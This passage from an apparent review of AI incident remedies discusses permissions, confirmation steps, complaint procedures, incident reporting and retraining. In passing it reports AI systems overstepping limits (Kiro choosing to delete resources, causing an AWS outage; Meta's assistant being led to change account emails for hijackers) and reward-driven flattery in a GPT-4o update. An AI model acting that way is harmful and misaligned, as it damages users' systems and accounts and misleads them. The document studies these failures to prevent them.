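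Hardly anyone has measured the fraction. The controlled rebuilds by Wang and colleagues come closest. In them, harm became much rarer when the request named a safe way to do the task. But the rebuilds don't show how much effort it would take to get real users to name the safe way, assuming the users knew of one.

### Remedies that work without a diagnosis

Some measures can prevent an incident whichever of several causes is behind it. If Meta's assistant had been unable to add a new email address to an account, the Instagram takeovers would have failed whether the fault lay with the hackers, the instructions or the model's training. Narrower permissions would also have prevented the AWS outage, whatever led Kiro to choose deletion. But such restrictions also block some legitimate uses. An assistant that can't change an email address, for example, can't help some people who are locked out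 of their accounts.

Li and colleagues give a more general reason to expect such measures to work. Many harms, such as those from invented court citations, happen only when two things fail, so preventing either failure may be enough. A court that automatically checked every citation on filing would catch the invented ones even if no one knew why models produce them.

Confirmation before a high-impact action works the same way. Near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a weapon, an error Jiao and colleagues regard as ordinary. A confirmation step could have kept armed police from responding, even if the detector had made the same error.

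However, a confirmation step depends on the person doing it, and Hoffmann describes several ways people fail at this. They tend to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is and to stay close to its first suggestion. US road safety investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system had handed back control less than a second before impact. Doctors who use NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, are officially allowed to overrule the score, but many fear losing their licence if they seem to overprescribe. A useful confirmation step therefore needs enough time, independent information and a reviewer who can safely say no. Showing reviewers the system's reasons does not reliably help, and in some studies it made these biases worse.

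People also need a way to challenge decisions. Hoffmann recommends complaint procedures with human review, run by the organisation that uses the system. In Arkansas, such a procedure might have restored people's hours of home care before a court uncovered the faulty calculations.

Incident reporting does not depend on a label either, because a company can report what happened before it knows why. Hoffmann wants reporting to be mandatory, as do Jiao and colleagues, who would add details such as the age band of any child involved and whether the child used the system or only appeared in its output. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, whereas an emergency team may need the information within hours or minutes. A report does not prevent harm by itself, but it can prompt other organisations to switch off the same feature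 while investigators look for the cause.

The case for all these measures rests mainly on individual incidents and on reasoning about how the measures work. Neither Hoffmann nor Jiao and colleagues measured how much harm they prevent. The measures also have predictable gaps. Someone who runs a downloaded image model at home sets their own permissions and has nobody to ask for confirmation. A chatbot that slowly makes a teenager dependent on it may never take an action important enough to need approval.

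### Remedies that need the right label

Other remedies help only if the diagnosis is correct. Banning accounts works against malicious users but does not make careless users more careful. Education may help careless users, and Li and colleagues recommend it for that reason, citing a Canadian lawyer who said she had not known that ChatGPT could invent legal cases. But Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew more about AI distrusted its recommendations too much and so made less accurate decisions.

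The distinction between specification and generalization failures matters most to whoever retrains the model. The usual remedy for a generalization failure is to train on more varied situations. That helped in the CoinRun experiment, where the reward was already correct and rewriting it would have achieved nothing. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o probably needed a change to the reward instead. If the thumbs-up signal was rewarding flattery, training on a wider range of conversations with the same signal could have taught the model to flatter in even more situations.
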